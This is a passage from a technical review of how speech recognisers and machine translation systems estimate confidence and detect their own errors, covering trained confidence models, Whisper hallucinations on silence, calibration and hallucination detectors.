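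Oneață and colleagues also trained four more models and used them to score the original model's transcripts. Averaging the four gave an AUPR of 30.9%, compared with 28.6% for one of them alone and 32.0% for one with temperature scaling. Combining the ensemble with temperature scaling gave 34.6%. All four figures are below the original model's 42.2%, but the new models trained for only 10 passes through the data, compared with 120 for the original. The experiment therefore shows that a well-trained model matters, but it provides little evidence of how a fully trained ensemble would perform.

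Researchers still combine token scores into word scores in different ways. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) uses the average because it corrects for word length, although averaging had the lowest AUPR for log-probabilities in the 2021 comparison.

### Training a separate confidence model

Softmax probabilities also depend on training details unrelated to confidence, such as label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct token less than full probability and spread the rest over the vocabulary. When Li and colleagues removed label smoothing from their recogniser, its word error rate on clean audiobooks rose from 7.5% to 10.6%, but its probabilities separated right tokens from wrong ones more reliably. A developer who relies on softmax confidence may therefore have to accept less accurate transcripts to get better confidence scores.

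Their solution was to leave the recogniser unchanged and train a small confidence model on top of it. For each token in a transcript, the model receives three inputs:

- a summary of the part of the audio that the recogniser attended to
- the internal state of the recogniser's decoder
- a vector that represents the token itself

A layer of 256 units combines these inputs into a number between 0 and 1. The addition made the recogniser 0.4% larger.

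The confidence model learns to predict labels made by comparing the recogniser's output with correct transcripts. For each training recording, beam search produced eight candidate transcripts, and an edit-distance alignment matched each one to the correct text. Correct tokens get 1, and substituted or extra tokens get 0. If the correct text is "A B C D" and the candidate is "A C C D", the labels are 1, 0, 1, 1. A recogniser makes few errors on its own training data, so Li and colleagues hid random stretches of the audio to cause more errors.

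On the harder audiobooks, the word-level AUPR, with correctly recognised words as the positive class, rose from 92.7% to 96.2%. Normalised cross-entropy rose from 0.195 to 0.270 after both methods were calibrated in the same way. Most of the confident mistakes at high thresholds also disappeared. The improvement carried over to newspaper articles read aloud, where the AUPR rose from 93.5% to 97.0%.

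The confidence model was especially useful when the recogniser's search included a separate language model. The language model lowered the word error rate on clean audiobooks from 7.5% to 6.8%, but the normalised cross-entropy of the softmax scores worsened from 0.269 to 0.103. The confidence model's normalised cross-entropy fell only from 0.350 to 0.337.

Labelling tokens can mark errors in a correct word, because the same word can be split into tokens in several ways. If the correct transcript divides "morning" into "morn" and "ing" while the recogniser produces "mor" and "ning", the alignment marks two errors. In *Learning Word-Level Confidence For Subword End-to-End ASR*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2021) therefore labelled whole words and read each word's confidence from its last token. Their network could also use information from the word's earlier tokens. They tested it on about 14,000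 Google voice searches. The table gives results in per cent, with wrong words as the positive class for the AUPR.

| Source of the confidence score | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 87.3 | 28.0 |
| Confidence model with token labels | 88.5 | 34.7 |
| Confidence model with word labels | 92.8 | 46.6 |
| Word labels and eight candidate transcripts | 94.1 | 50.8 |

Both middle rows use a Transformer, so most of the improvement between them probably comes from the labels. In the last row, the model also takes the recogniser's alternatives as input. A word that appears in most of them is more likely to be right, and a lattice posterior uses the same evidence. On synthetic speech containing rare place names, word labels made less difference, and the AUPR fell from 69.0% to 68.2%.

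Qiu and colleagues used the scores to decide which utterances a phone should send to a larger recogniser on a server. The phone's recogniser was better on voice searches (a word error rate of 5.2%, against 6.4% for the server's) but much worse on rare names (17.9%, against 9.7%). With a threshold of 0.85, the phone kept 87% of the voice searches and 53% of the utterances with rare names. The combined system's error rates were 5.2% on voice searches, the same as the phone's, and 9.6% on rare names, slightly lower than the server's.

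### Words missing from the transcript

A confidence model of this kind scores only the words in the transcript, so it gives no score to a word that the recogniser left out. If the speaker says "meet me at the north gate" and the transcript reads "meet me at north gate", every word in the transcript is right. A good confidence model should give all five words high scores, so their average would be high even though "the" is missing.

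Qiu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence with Deletion Prediction*, trained a model to predict how many words are missing from each gap between words, as well as before the first and after the last. It learns from the true counts through Poisson regression, a standard method for predicting counts. For each word, it also predicts the probabilities that the word is correct, substituted or extra. Adding up these predictions gives an estimate of the word error rate:

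estimated rate = (D + I + S) ÷ (L + D − I)

D, I and S are the expected numbers of missing, extra and substituted words, and L is the number of words in the transcript. Suppose the model predicts 0.9 missing words, 0.1 extra words and 0.2 substitutions in the five-word transcript. The estimated error rate is 1.2 ÷ 5.8, or 21%, close to the true rate of one error in six words (17%). An estimate based on the average word confidence would be only 6%.

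The model's third task is to predict whether the whole utterance is free of errors. On voice searches, training on all three tasks instead of word labels alone raised the AUROC for finding perfect transcripts from 76.5% to 81.0%. Most of this gain came from the whole-utterance task. Deletion prediction mainly improved the estimate of word error rate, whose root mean square error fell slightly, from 0.226 to 0.213. Missing words therefore remained hard to detect, even with training on deletions.

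Training a model to detect missing words can also help it judge the words nearby. In one example, the recogniser replaced "upsal at" with "absolut", which the alignment counted as one missing word and one substitution. The model's confidence in "absolut" was 0.62 when trained on word labels alone and 0.24 when trained on all three tasks. Its confidence in the next word, "greene", which was also wrong, fell only from 0.95 to 0.92.

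Another approach is to score the whole utterance. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, trained a model to distinguish correct transcripts from the recogniser's own wrong candidates. A missing word makes a candidate wrong, so the model learns about deletions without separate labels for them. On harder audiobooks, its area under the precision-recall curve for identifying error-free transcripts was 67.9%, compared with 52.9% for the recogniser's own probability. Averaging the scores of a token-level confidence model gave 50.1%, so a model that scores tokens well may not score whole utterances well.

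### Confidence on unfamiliar speech

Malinin and Gales objected to confidence models because unfamiliar data might make these models unreliable too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition*.

Their recogniser had about 600 million parameters in its encoder, the part that processes the audio. The encoder was first trained on 57,700 hours of audiobooks without transcripts, and the recogniser was then trained on 100 hours with transcripts. They trained one confidence model for words and another for whole utterances on the same 100 hours. They tested both on audiobooks, TED talks and Switchboard calls, which differ from audiobooks in recording quality, vocabulary and style.

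The next table gives equal error rates. A detector's equal error rate is the share of correct outputs it rejects when its threshold is set so that it accepts the same share of wrong ones. Guessing gives 50%, and lower is better.

| Test set | Word error rate | Words: softmax | Words: confidence model | Utterances: softmax | Utterances: confidence model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | 2.7 | 21.6 | 16.4 | 42.0 | 21.5 |
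| Harder audiobooks | 4.9 | 19.9 | 15.4 | 38.6 | 18.4 |
| TED talks | 9.4 | 24.1 | 18.3 | 47.7 | 23.2 |
| Switchboard calls | 28.3 | 20.2 | 18.6 | 36.6 | 28.4 |

The trained models beat softmax everywhere, so the strongest form of the objection does not hold. But their advantage shrank on the least familiar speech. At the utterance level, the confidence model halved the equal error rate on TED talks but reduced it by less than a quarter on Switchboard.

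The AUPR for utterances fell more steeply, from 91.7% on clean audiobooks to 52.3% on Switchboard. Much of this decline was due to the recogniser rather than the detector. Only 17.3% of the Switchboard transcripts were error-free, compared with 68.6% for clean audiobooks, so guessing would also have scored far lower on Switchboard.

Li and colleagues then tried to improve the confidence models without transcribing any of the new speech by hand for training. They had the recogniser transcribe it and treated that transcript as correct. During training, they hid parts of the same audio, had the recogniser transcribe it again, and labelled each word by whether it agreed with the first transcript. But if the recogniser makes the same mistake both times, this method labels the wrong word as correct. Li and colleagues mixed one part of this material with nine parts of the original training data.

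The other remedy was to train a language model on text from the new domain and give its predictions to the confidence models as an extra input. The reasoning was that a word is more likely to be right if it is plausible in either domain. On TED talks, the pseudo-transcripts lowered the equal error rate for utterances from 23.2% to 20.1%, the language model lowered it to 22.0%, and both together lowered it to 19.2%. The language model alone did not help for words.

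The next table shows the effect of using both remedies. The last row takes the 200 transcripts with the highest confidence scores under each method and gives the share that contain at least one error.

| Measure | TED: softmax | TED: confidence model | TED: with remedies | Switchboard: softmax | Switchboard: confidence model | Switchboard: with remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate for words, % | 24.1 | 18.3 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 18.6 | 14.8 |
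| Normalised cross-entropy | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Expected calibration error, % | 6.2 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Errors in the top 200, % | 48.5 | 25.5 | 18.5 | 57.5 | 23.0 | 17.0 |

On TED talks, the original confidence model had a lower calibration error than softmax but a worse normalised cross-entropy. A few very confident mistakes could explain this, since they affect normalised cross-entropy much more than calibration error. The remedies improved both measures. All the calibration figures were measured after an adjustment fitted on a development set with correct transcripts, so they do not describe a system with no labelled speech.

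The last row is relevant to training a recogniser on its own most confident transcripts. Across the whole test sets, 72.1% of the TED transcripts and 82.7% of the Switchboard transcripts contained an error. With the remedies, the figures for the 200 most confident transcripts were 18.5% and 17.0%.

The remedies also helped a stronger recogniser. When Li and colleagues included untranscribed speech from the new domains in the encoder's earlier training, the word error rate on Switchboard fell from 28.3% to 24.2%. Adding the remedies to the confidence model then lowered the equal error rate for utterances from 25.6% to 23.1%.

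### Confidence scores for Whisper

OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, which covers much more speech than earlier recognisers were trained on. In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) turned copies of Whisper into confidence models by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single confidence score. They trained the copies on about 1,700 hours of English from Common Voice. Each copy takes a recording and a finished transcript, and scores every word in the transcript.

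They tested copies of the smallest Whisper model and of a large one on transcripts from Whisper-large. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, on six of their nine test sets. The separate confidence model follows the word-level design of Qiu and colleagues.

| Test set | Softmax | Separate confidence model | Whisper-tiny copy | Whisper-large copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice, as in training | 86.2 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 94.4 |
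| Clean English audiobooks | 78.3 | 79.9 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| European Parliament | 73.6 | 70.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| Dinner-party conversations | 69.4 | 73.2 | 86.5 | 89.8 |
| French audiobooks | 71.1 | 70.9 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Portuguese audiobooks | 79.4 | 73.2 | 77.4 | 86.3 |

Aggarwal and colleagues write that the separate confidence model beat softmax on every dataset, but its AUROC was lower than softmax's on five of the nine. This supports the 2021 finding that trained confidence models lose their advantage on unfamiliar speech. The large Whisper copy lost much less of its advantage and was the best on all nine datasets, even in languages absent from its confidence training, probably because its earlier training was broad.

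The large copy could also score the words in a different recogniser's transcripts. On transcripts from a commercial service, its AUROC was 93.8%, compared with 86.2% for the service's own confidence scores. *Modeling Confidence in Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) had already found that stronger recognisers were generally better at finding the errors in a given transcript, except when the transcript was their own. Checking a transcript this way takes more computation because it requires running a second large model. The copy also scores only the words in the transcript, so it still misses errors where the recogniser left a word out.

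### Text from silence and noise

Whisper can also produce fluent text when a recording contains no speech. Word error rate is undefined for such a recording because the correct transcript has no words. Any text Whisper produces is wrong, so a detector of non-speech audio would also detect these errors.

*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), by Barański and colleagues, found that Whisper large-v3 returned text for 40.3% of non-speech recordings, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The text was often repeated acknowledgements, fillers, applause markers or phrases typical of subtitles. Hallucinations are much rarer in ordinary speech. The 2026 paper also cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, in which about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions contained unsupported content, and roughly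 38% of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading. Hallucinations were more common in recordings with long pauses.

Whisper's standard software filters out silence partly by using the model's confidence. It discards a segment if the estimated probability of "no speech" is above 0.6 and the average log-probability per token is below −1.0, equivalent to a typical token probability of 0.37. A hallucination passes the filter if its tokens are probable enough. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) used these thresholds to define hallucinations in recordings without speech. The table gives the rates in per cent.

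| Test recordings | Whisper small | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| WHAM! | 66.9 | 92.0 |
| FSD50K (assorted sounds) | 81.9 | 75.0 |
| UrbanSound8K (city sounds) | 67.0 | 95.2 |
| Full test set | 72.6 | 86.8 |

These rates are far above 40.3%, but the studies used different recordings and definitions, so neither gives a general rate. The larger model was not consistently safer. The figures show only that the default thresholds work badly. Log-probability might still rank noise below speech, as it did for meetings and French speech in Malinin and Gales's experiments, so a better threshold might work.

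Changing Whisper's other settings helps only a little. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that Whisper hallucinated least when beam search kept a single candidate, and that an optional threshold for skipping silence helped slightly. Hallucinations were noticeably more common in recordings longer than 30 seconds, the length of audio that Whisper decodes at once.

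A confidence model could in principle learn to reject hallucinated words, since its training labels count extra words as errors. But Aggarwal and colleagues tested their model on nine collections that all consist of speech, so its high scores don't show that it would flag text produced from silence. The 2026 work on detection instead examines Whisper's internal activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express the activations as a small number of active features. This approach does not depend on the output's probability, which can be high for a stock subtitle phrase even when nobody said it.

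## Does a translation model's probability reveal bad translations?

In Malinin and Gales's translation experiments, the best way to find bad output was to rank it by length-normalised log-probability. This worked only moderately well, with a prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of 45.8% for English–German. One reason is that a translation's probability estimates how likely that exact wording is to appear beside the source sentence in data like the training set, not how good the translation is. A good translation can have a low probability because many other wordings are equally good. Similar mistakes in the training data can also give a bad translation a high probability.

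### Probability spread over many wordings

Suppose one sentence has four equally good translations and another has a hundred. A perfect model would give each translation of the first sentence a probability of 0.25 and each translation of the second 0.01. A detector that ranks by probability would flag a translation of the second sentence first, even though both translations are right.

Real models spread their probability across a very large number of possible translations. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) studied an English–French model trained on 35.5 million sentence pairs. Its translations were about as good as human ones, with professional translators preferring the model's version of 46.4% of sentences and the human version of 42.0%. But the candidates from an ordinary beam search of width five covered only 14.6% of the model's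 probability on average, and 10,000 random samples covered only 24.9%.

Some of this spread comes from the task itself. The English sentence "My friend has arrived" does not specify whether the friend is a man or a woman, but a French translation has to. A translator can also choose between active and passive sentences, or leave out optional words.

The model spread its probability more widely than this ambiguity justified, giving too much to wordings that translators would not choose and too little to good ones. Ott and colleagues collected ten extra human translations for each of 500 sentences. Two human translations of the same sentence into French resembled each other more, with an average BLEU score of 44.5, than two random samples from the model, which averaged 28.6.

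The total probability of a large set of candidates was more reliable. For example, if 200 candidates from beam search had a total probability of 0.4, the human reference was among them about 40% of the time. This is of little use to a system that returns one translation, because the total doesn't show whether that translation is good.

### Confident copies

Mistakes in the training data can make a bad translation highly probable. Ott and colleagues found that in 1.1 to 2.0% of the training pairs for two popular benchmarks, the "translation" was entirely or mostly a copy of the source sentence. Much of the training text comes from automatic searches of the web, which sometimes pair a sentence with itself.

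A model trained on such pairs gives a low probability to the first copied word, but after about three copied tokens it gives each further copied token a probability close to 1. If the first token of a 20-token copy has a probability of 0.01 and each of the other nineteen has 0.99, the whole copy has a probability of 0.008. A sound 20-token translation in which every token has a probability of 0.75 has a probability of only 0.003. The copy still scores higher when log-probability is divided by length, with an average of −0.24 per token compared with −0.29 for the translation.

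A narrow beam usually drops the copy because its first token is improbable. A wider beam is more likely to keep the copy, which then becomes more probable than the real translations. This helps explain why a more thorough search can make translations worse. When Ott and colleagues replaced 1% of the translations in a clean training set with copies, BLEU fell by 3.3 points with a beam of 20 candidates. Filtering the training data and discarding candidates that shared at least half their words with the source removed most of the damage.

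Malinin and Gales trained their systems on data from the same competitions, so copied pairs may also explain why those systems copied French and German input with such high confidence.

### The most probable translation is often empty

Even a wide beam examines only a tiny fraction of the possible outputs. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that always finds the most probable one. Each extra token lowers the probability of a sequence, so once the search has found one complete translation, it can discard any partial translation that is already less probable. The search is too slow for everyday use, but they used it to find an English–German Transformer's most probable translation for each of 2,169 news sentences.

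| Search method | BLEU | Most probable output missed, % | Empty translations, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate at a time | 29.3 | 73.6 | 0.0 |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7 | 0.0 |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.0 | 51.8 |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable output was empty. An empty output needs only one token, the marker that ends the sentence, while the probability of a full translation is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If every token of a 20-token translation has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of 0.0008, so an empty output with a probability of 0.001 is more probable. For source sentences longer than 40 tokens, the empty output was almost always the most probable. With a larger and more accurate Transformer, it was still the most probable for 25.8% of sentences.

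Length normalisation removes this failure because it compares the end marker's log-probability of −6.9 with an average of −0.36. On the shorter test that Stahlberg and Byrne could run with this correction, exact search scored 36.4 BLEU, up from 27.2 without it. Ordinary beam search without the correction still did slightly better, at 37.0. So even after correcting for length, the output with the highest model score was not always the best translation.

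Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that these failures are due more to the choice to output the most probable sequence than to the model. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, and drew 1,000 random samples for each sentence. Depending on the language pair, an empty translation appeared at least once for 2.8 to 33.3% of the test sentences. For those sentences, it averaged only 1.2 of the 1,000 samples. An empty translation can be the most probable output despite its low probability, because the model can give every other output even less.

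The translations that beam search finds can also be rare. For Nepali and Sinhala, the beam-search translation was among the 1,000 samples for only 4.8 to 8.4% of test sentences. Eikema and Aziz therefore recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which chooses the candidate that most resembles the other samples:

score of candidate h = (1/S) Σₛ similarity(yₛ, h)

Suppose four samples are "The meeting starts at nine", "The meeting begins at nine", "The session starts at nine" and an empty output. The first shares four of its five words with each of the next two and none with the empty output, so its average similarity to the other three is 0.53. The second and third average 0.47 each, and the empty output averages zero. The first sample is chosen, even though no sample occurred twice. Xiao and colleagues chose among their dropout translations in much the same way.

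With 30 samples, the method beat beam search on the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, averaging 26.0 against 24.3 on METEOR, an automatic score that suits single sentences better than BLEU does. It lost on German, 34.4 to 37.1. These models were trained without label smoothing. With label smoothing, beam search scored 25.9 on the Nepali and Sinhala tests, which removed most of the method's advantage. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a later work on pretrained Transformers, shares the view that a model should be judged by its whole distribution, but it looks for the causes of bad top-ranked outputs instead of treating them as arbitrary.

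These results do not rule out using probability to detect errors. Exact search finds empty outputs that beam search almost never returns, and a detector only has to rank the outputs the system returns. How well it ranks them depends on the model's confidence in ordinary translations.

### Calibration with and without the right beginning

Researchers have two ways to test whether a translation model's token probabilities are calibrated. One gives the model the correct beginning of a reference translation and checks its prediction of the next token. The other lets the model write the whole translation, as it would in actual use, so each prediction follows the model's own earlier words, including any mistakes.

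In *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, Kumar and Sarawagi (2019) applied the first test to six publicly available models. They extended expected calibration error to count every token in the vocabulary, weighted by its probability, because beam search considers more than the top token. The calibration error ranged from 2.9% for a Transformer to 9.8% for an English–Vietnamese model. Where the English–Vietnamese model was most confident, its confidence averaged 0.98 and its accuracy was 0.82.

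The end-of-sentence marker had the worst calibration. When one English–German model predicted it with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, the model was right only 60% of the time. A model that is overconfident about ending a sentence produces translations that are too short, and its probability may be high even at the point where words are missing.

Small calibration errors can also change which translation the system chooses. In an example from Kumar and Sarawagi, the correct translation starts with "That's", and the model gives "That's" a probability of 0.6 and "It's" 0.4. The best continuation has a probability of 0.6 after "That's" and 0.91 after "It's". The complete translations therefore score 0.360 and 0.364, and the system chooses the wrong one. If the model had given the first words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the correct translation would have won by 0.42 to 0.27.

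They reduced the errors with a temperature that varied from token to token. It depended partly on how much of the source the model had already covered, which better indicated whether the translation was finished. This lowered the Vietnamese model's calibration error from 9.8% to 3.5% and raised its BLEU score from 26.2 to 26.6. Ordinary temperature scaling, which uses one temperature for all tokens, lowered the error almost as much (to 3.8%) but reduced BLEU to 26.0. It also made the Transformer's calibration worse.

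In *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Wang, Tu and colleagues ran both tests on the same models. For an English–German Transformer, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.39 percentage points when the model continued correct partial translations and 15.83 when it continued its own. They found the same pattern for English–Japanese and Chinese–English. A model that looks well calibrated during development can therefore be badly overconfident in use.

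Part of the larger gap probably comes from marking tokens right or wrong by aligning each output with a single reference. If the reference is "Die Sitzung beginnt um neun" and the model writes "Das Treffen fängt um neun an", only "um" and "neun" match, so four of the six tokens are marked wrong even though the translation is good. With an average confidence of 0.7, the model would appear overconfident by 37 percentage points on this sentence. The first test suffers less from this problem because the model is given the correct beginning, which commits it to the reference's wording.

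The training method made a large difference. The next table shows how two common techniques affected the English–German model, measured on its own output. Wang and colleagues designed graduated label smoothing, a variant that reduces the target probability more for tokens on which the model is already confident.

| Training method | BLEU | Calibration error, % |
|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | 23.0 | 25.5 |
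| Label smoothing | 24.5 | 15.0 |
| Dropout | 27.5 | 20.8 |
| Dropout and label smoothing | 27.7 | 14.3 |
| Dropout and graduated label smoothing | 27.8 | 5.1 |

The last two rows have almost the same BLEU score but very different calibration errors, so a developer who looks only at translation quality would miss the improvement. Better calibration also doesn't necessarily mean better error detection. In Li and colleagues' speech recogniser, removing label smoothing made the probabilities better at separating right tokens from wrong ones.

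Larger models translated better but were slightly worse calibrated. Doubling the width of the whole network raised the calibration error from 14.3% to 16.1%. Enlarging only the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, avoided most of this increase and gave better translations than enlarging the whole network.

The direction of the calibration error was also modestly related to the kind of translation error. Overconfident tokens tended to be mistranslated or superfluous words, while underconfident tokens were more often associated with missing words. This is a problem for a detector that flags low confidence, because the wrong words it most important to catch are often those with too much confidence.

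### Agreement with human ratings

Human ratings avoid the problem of a single reference. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, collected ratings for translations of Wikipedia sentences in six language pairs. Professional translators rated each translation from 0 to 100, with six raters for each sentence in the test sets. The translation models' training data ranged from 564,000 sentence pairs for Nepali–English to 23.7 million for English–German.

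The study compared trained quality estimators with scores computed from the translation system alone. Most neural quality estimation at the time treated that system as a black box. The trained estimators each learned from 7,000 rated translations per language pair. The Predictor–Estimator first learns to predict the words of human translations, then uses its internal features to predict quality. The other builds on BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text.

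The scores from inside the system fall into three groups. The first uses an ordinary translation run and includes length-normalised log-probability, the average entropy over the vocabulary, and the spread of the log-probabilities within the sentence. The second repeats the calculation 30 times with Monte Carlo dropout. The third uses attention weights, which indicate how strongly each output token depends on each source token. If the weights for an output token are spread over the whole source sentence, the system may not have linked that token to a specific part of the source.

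The table gives the correlation between each score and the human ratings. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relation, and 0 means none. The signs are adjusted so that a positive value always means the score works as intended.

| Score | Sinhala–English | Nepali–English | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
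| Entropy | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Spread of log-probabilities | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Dropout: average log-probability | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Dropout: variance | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Dropout: similarity of translations | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Attention, best setting | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
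| Trained: Predictor–Estimator | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Trained: BERT-based | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Plain log-probability did about as well as the Predictor–Estimator or better for every pair except Romanian–English. Across the six pairs, its mean correlation was 0.41, which rose to 0.49 when it was averaged over dropout runs, close to the BERT-based estimator's 0.51. Ten dropout runs were nearly as good as 30. In 2020, a developer with access to the translation system could therefore get most of the benefit of a trained estimator without collecting any ratings.

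The variance across dropout runs was much less useful than the average. Similarly, in Malinin and Gales's ensembles, ranking errors by disagreement between the models worked less well than ranking them by total uncertainty.

An Estonian sentence about fishing for Nile perch and kapenta in Lake Tanganyika shows why comparing the texts works. The system translated it as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri." One dropout run put a silver bullet in the translation, another a carpenter, and a third a puzzle and a coffin. For a sentence that the system translated well, the runs differed only in small word choices, such as "split" or "gap". Like BLEU variance, this comparison needs a new translation from every run, whereas the dropout average doesn't.

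Averaging log-probabilities over tokens hid one of the worst errors. The translations of two Estonian sentences had almost identical averages, −0.50 and −0.48, but received human ratings of 62 and 1. In the bad translation, common function words had very high probabilities and the words that carried the meaning had low ones. The spread of the log-probabilities captures this pattern. Among the scores available from an ordinary translation run, it performed best for English–German and English–Chinese.

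The attention results look better than they should because Fomicheva and colleagues used human ratings to choose the best part of the network for each language pair. Averaging the attention entropy over the whole network instead gave correlations between 0.09 and 0.38.

Every method did poorly on English–German, mainly because the translations' ratings varied so little. The average rating was 84.8, and half of the translations scored between 80.7 and 92.7. The BERT-based estimator's correlation of 0.27 shows that it could not rank good translations by small differences, but it might still catch a disastrous one. Comparing correlations across language pairs is therefore not a fair way to judge how well the methods detect serious errors.

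Translation quality and the usefulness of a system's probabilities do not always improve together. On 400 Estonian sentences, the correlation between probability and rated quality was higher for random sampling than for beam search (0.53 against 0.48), though sampling's average rating was lower (42 against 59). An ensemble of four models was best on both measures (0.54 and 61). When Fomicheva and colleagues kept training a single model, translation quality levelled off while the relation between probability and quality weakened. A model can reduce its training error further by becoming more confident about examples it already gets right.

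### What counts as a hallucination?

The most dangerous translation errors are fluent sentences that have little to do with the source, because a reader who doesn't know the source language can't tell that anything is wrong. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) divides hallucinations into three types and gives examples from a German–English system.

| Type | Meaning of the German source | System's translation |
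|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory: repeats words or phrases wrongly | When the rules make a compromise impossible, this is called aporia | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." |
| Strongly detached: keeps only a little of the source | Bus and underground tickets cost too much, above all in Stockholm | A sentence about a hotel "in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station" |
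| Fully detached: unrelated to the source | Go up to the rooms, open the windows, breathe deeply and marvel | "The staff were very friendly and helpful." |

A mistranslated name is not a hallucination under this definition, because it is still an attempt to translate something in the source. A translation that stops too early is not a hallucination either. Other researchers define hallucination differently, and some include omissions, so the rates they report are hard to compare.

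Hallucinations are far more common on unfamiliar text. In a manual evaluation of German–English systems, *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) found them in 1 to 2% of translations of familiar text and 33 to 35% of translations of text from other domains. The evaluation counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. It followed the method of *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), which also found more hallucination outside the training domain.

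One suspected cause of hallucinations is exposure bias. In training, the model predicts each word from the correct earlier words, but in translation it predicts from the words it has already produced. After one bad word, it may continue with whatever usually follows that word, regardless of the source sentence. Minimum risk training, in which the model learns from its own complete translations, reduced hallucinations by up to 21%. Most remained, so exposure bias is at best a partial explanation.

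Noise in the training data also causes hallucinations. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) showed that particular patterns of mismatched sentence pairs can produce both detached and oscillatory hallucinations. They also found that hallucinations can multiply when one model learns from another's output, as in distillation.

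### Detecting hallucinations

Hallucinations are rare on familiar text, so researchers had usually tested detectors on systems they had provoked into hallucinating, for example by altering the input. Guerreiro and colleagues instead looked for hallucinations that occurred naturally. They trained a Transformer on two-thirds of 5.8 million German–English sentence pairs and had it translate about 1.3 million clean sentences from the remaining third. Professional translators then checked 3,415 outputs that at least one of several detectors had rated among the worst.

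Even in this selection, 2,048 translations (60%) were correct. Another 1,073 contained ordinary errors, and 294 were hallucinations: 86 oscillatory, 90 strongly detached and 118 fully detached. The detectors differed in what they measured:

- Length-normalised log-probability. If the model loses touch with the source, it may also become less confident.
- The similarity between the translation and ten others produced with Monte Carlo dropout.
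- Attention to the source. A model that attends mostly to the end marker of the source, or ignores many of the source's words, may be making up its output.
- Simple rules, such as looking for phrases that repeat much more often in the translation than in the source.
- COMET-QE, a neural quality estimator that needs no reference translation.

The best detector available during normal use was log-probability, which the system computes anyway. It performed about as well as COMET, a neural metric that compares the output with a human reference translation, which users of a translation system don't have. Attention to the end marker, a popular warning sign in earlier work, was nearly useless because almost all the translations it flagged were correct. The repetition rule produced no false alarms in the annotated set, but it found only 32 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations and none of the detached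 ones.

COMET-QE was good at finding ordinary errors but poor at finding hallucinations. It flagged fewer than half as many hallucinations as either COMET or the simple uncertainty scores did. This may be partly because ratings of ordinary translations include few hallucinations for a quality estimator to learn from. A high correlation with human ratings therefore does not guarantee that an estimator will catch the most serious failures.

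A rule from work on unfamiliar text also failed. It treats translations that barely overlap with the reference as hallucinations, and it flagged only 2 of the 1.3 million outputs. Most hallucinations on familiar text share some short strings of letters with the reference by chance.

The annotated set favours the detectors that helped to select it. A fluent hallucination that every detector scored well would not have reached the translators, so the study ranks the detectors but cannot show how many hallucinations they all miss. The study also covers only one moderately sized model and one language direction. Large language models learn to translate from very different data, so the ranking may not hold for them.

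Detecting a bad translation can be the first step towards correcting it. Guerreiro and colleagues used dropout to generate several new translations of each flagged sentence and kept the one with the best quality score. The share of correct translations among the flagged sentences rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell to about a third of what it had been. False alarms do little harm, because the system only translates a few good sentences again.

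Dale, Voita and colleagues soon found a better detector than log-probability. Their paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022), measured how much of each translation came from the source sentence and how much from the words already written. After "The staff were very", for example, a model can predict "friendly" from its own output without using the source. Using a low source contribution as the warning sign doubled the accuracy of detection for the most severe hallucinations. The idea that hallucinating models rely too much on their own output was older, but *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) points out that the earlier evidence came from forcing random beginnings onto translations, not from real hallucinations.

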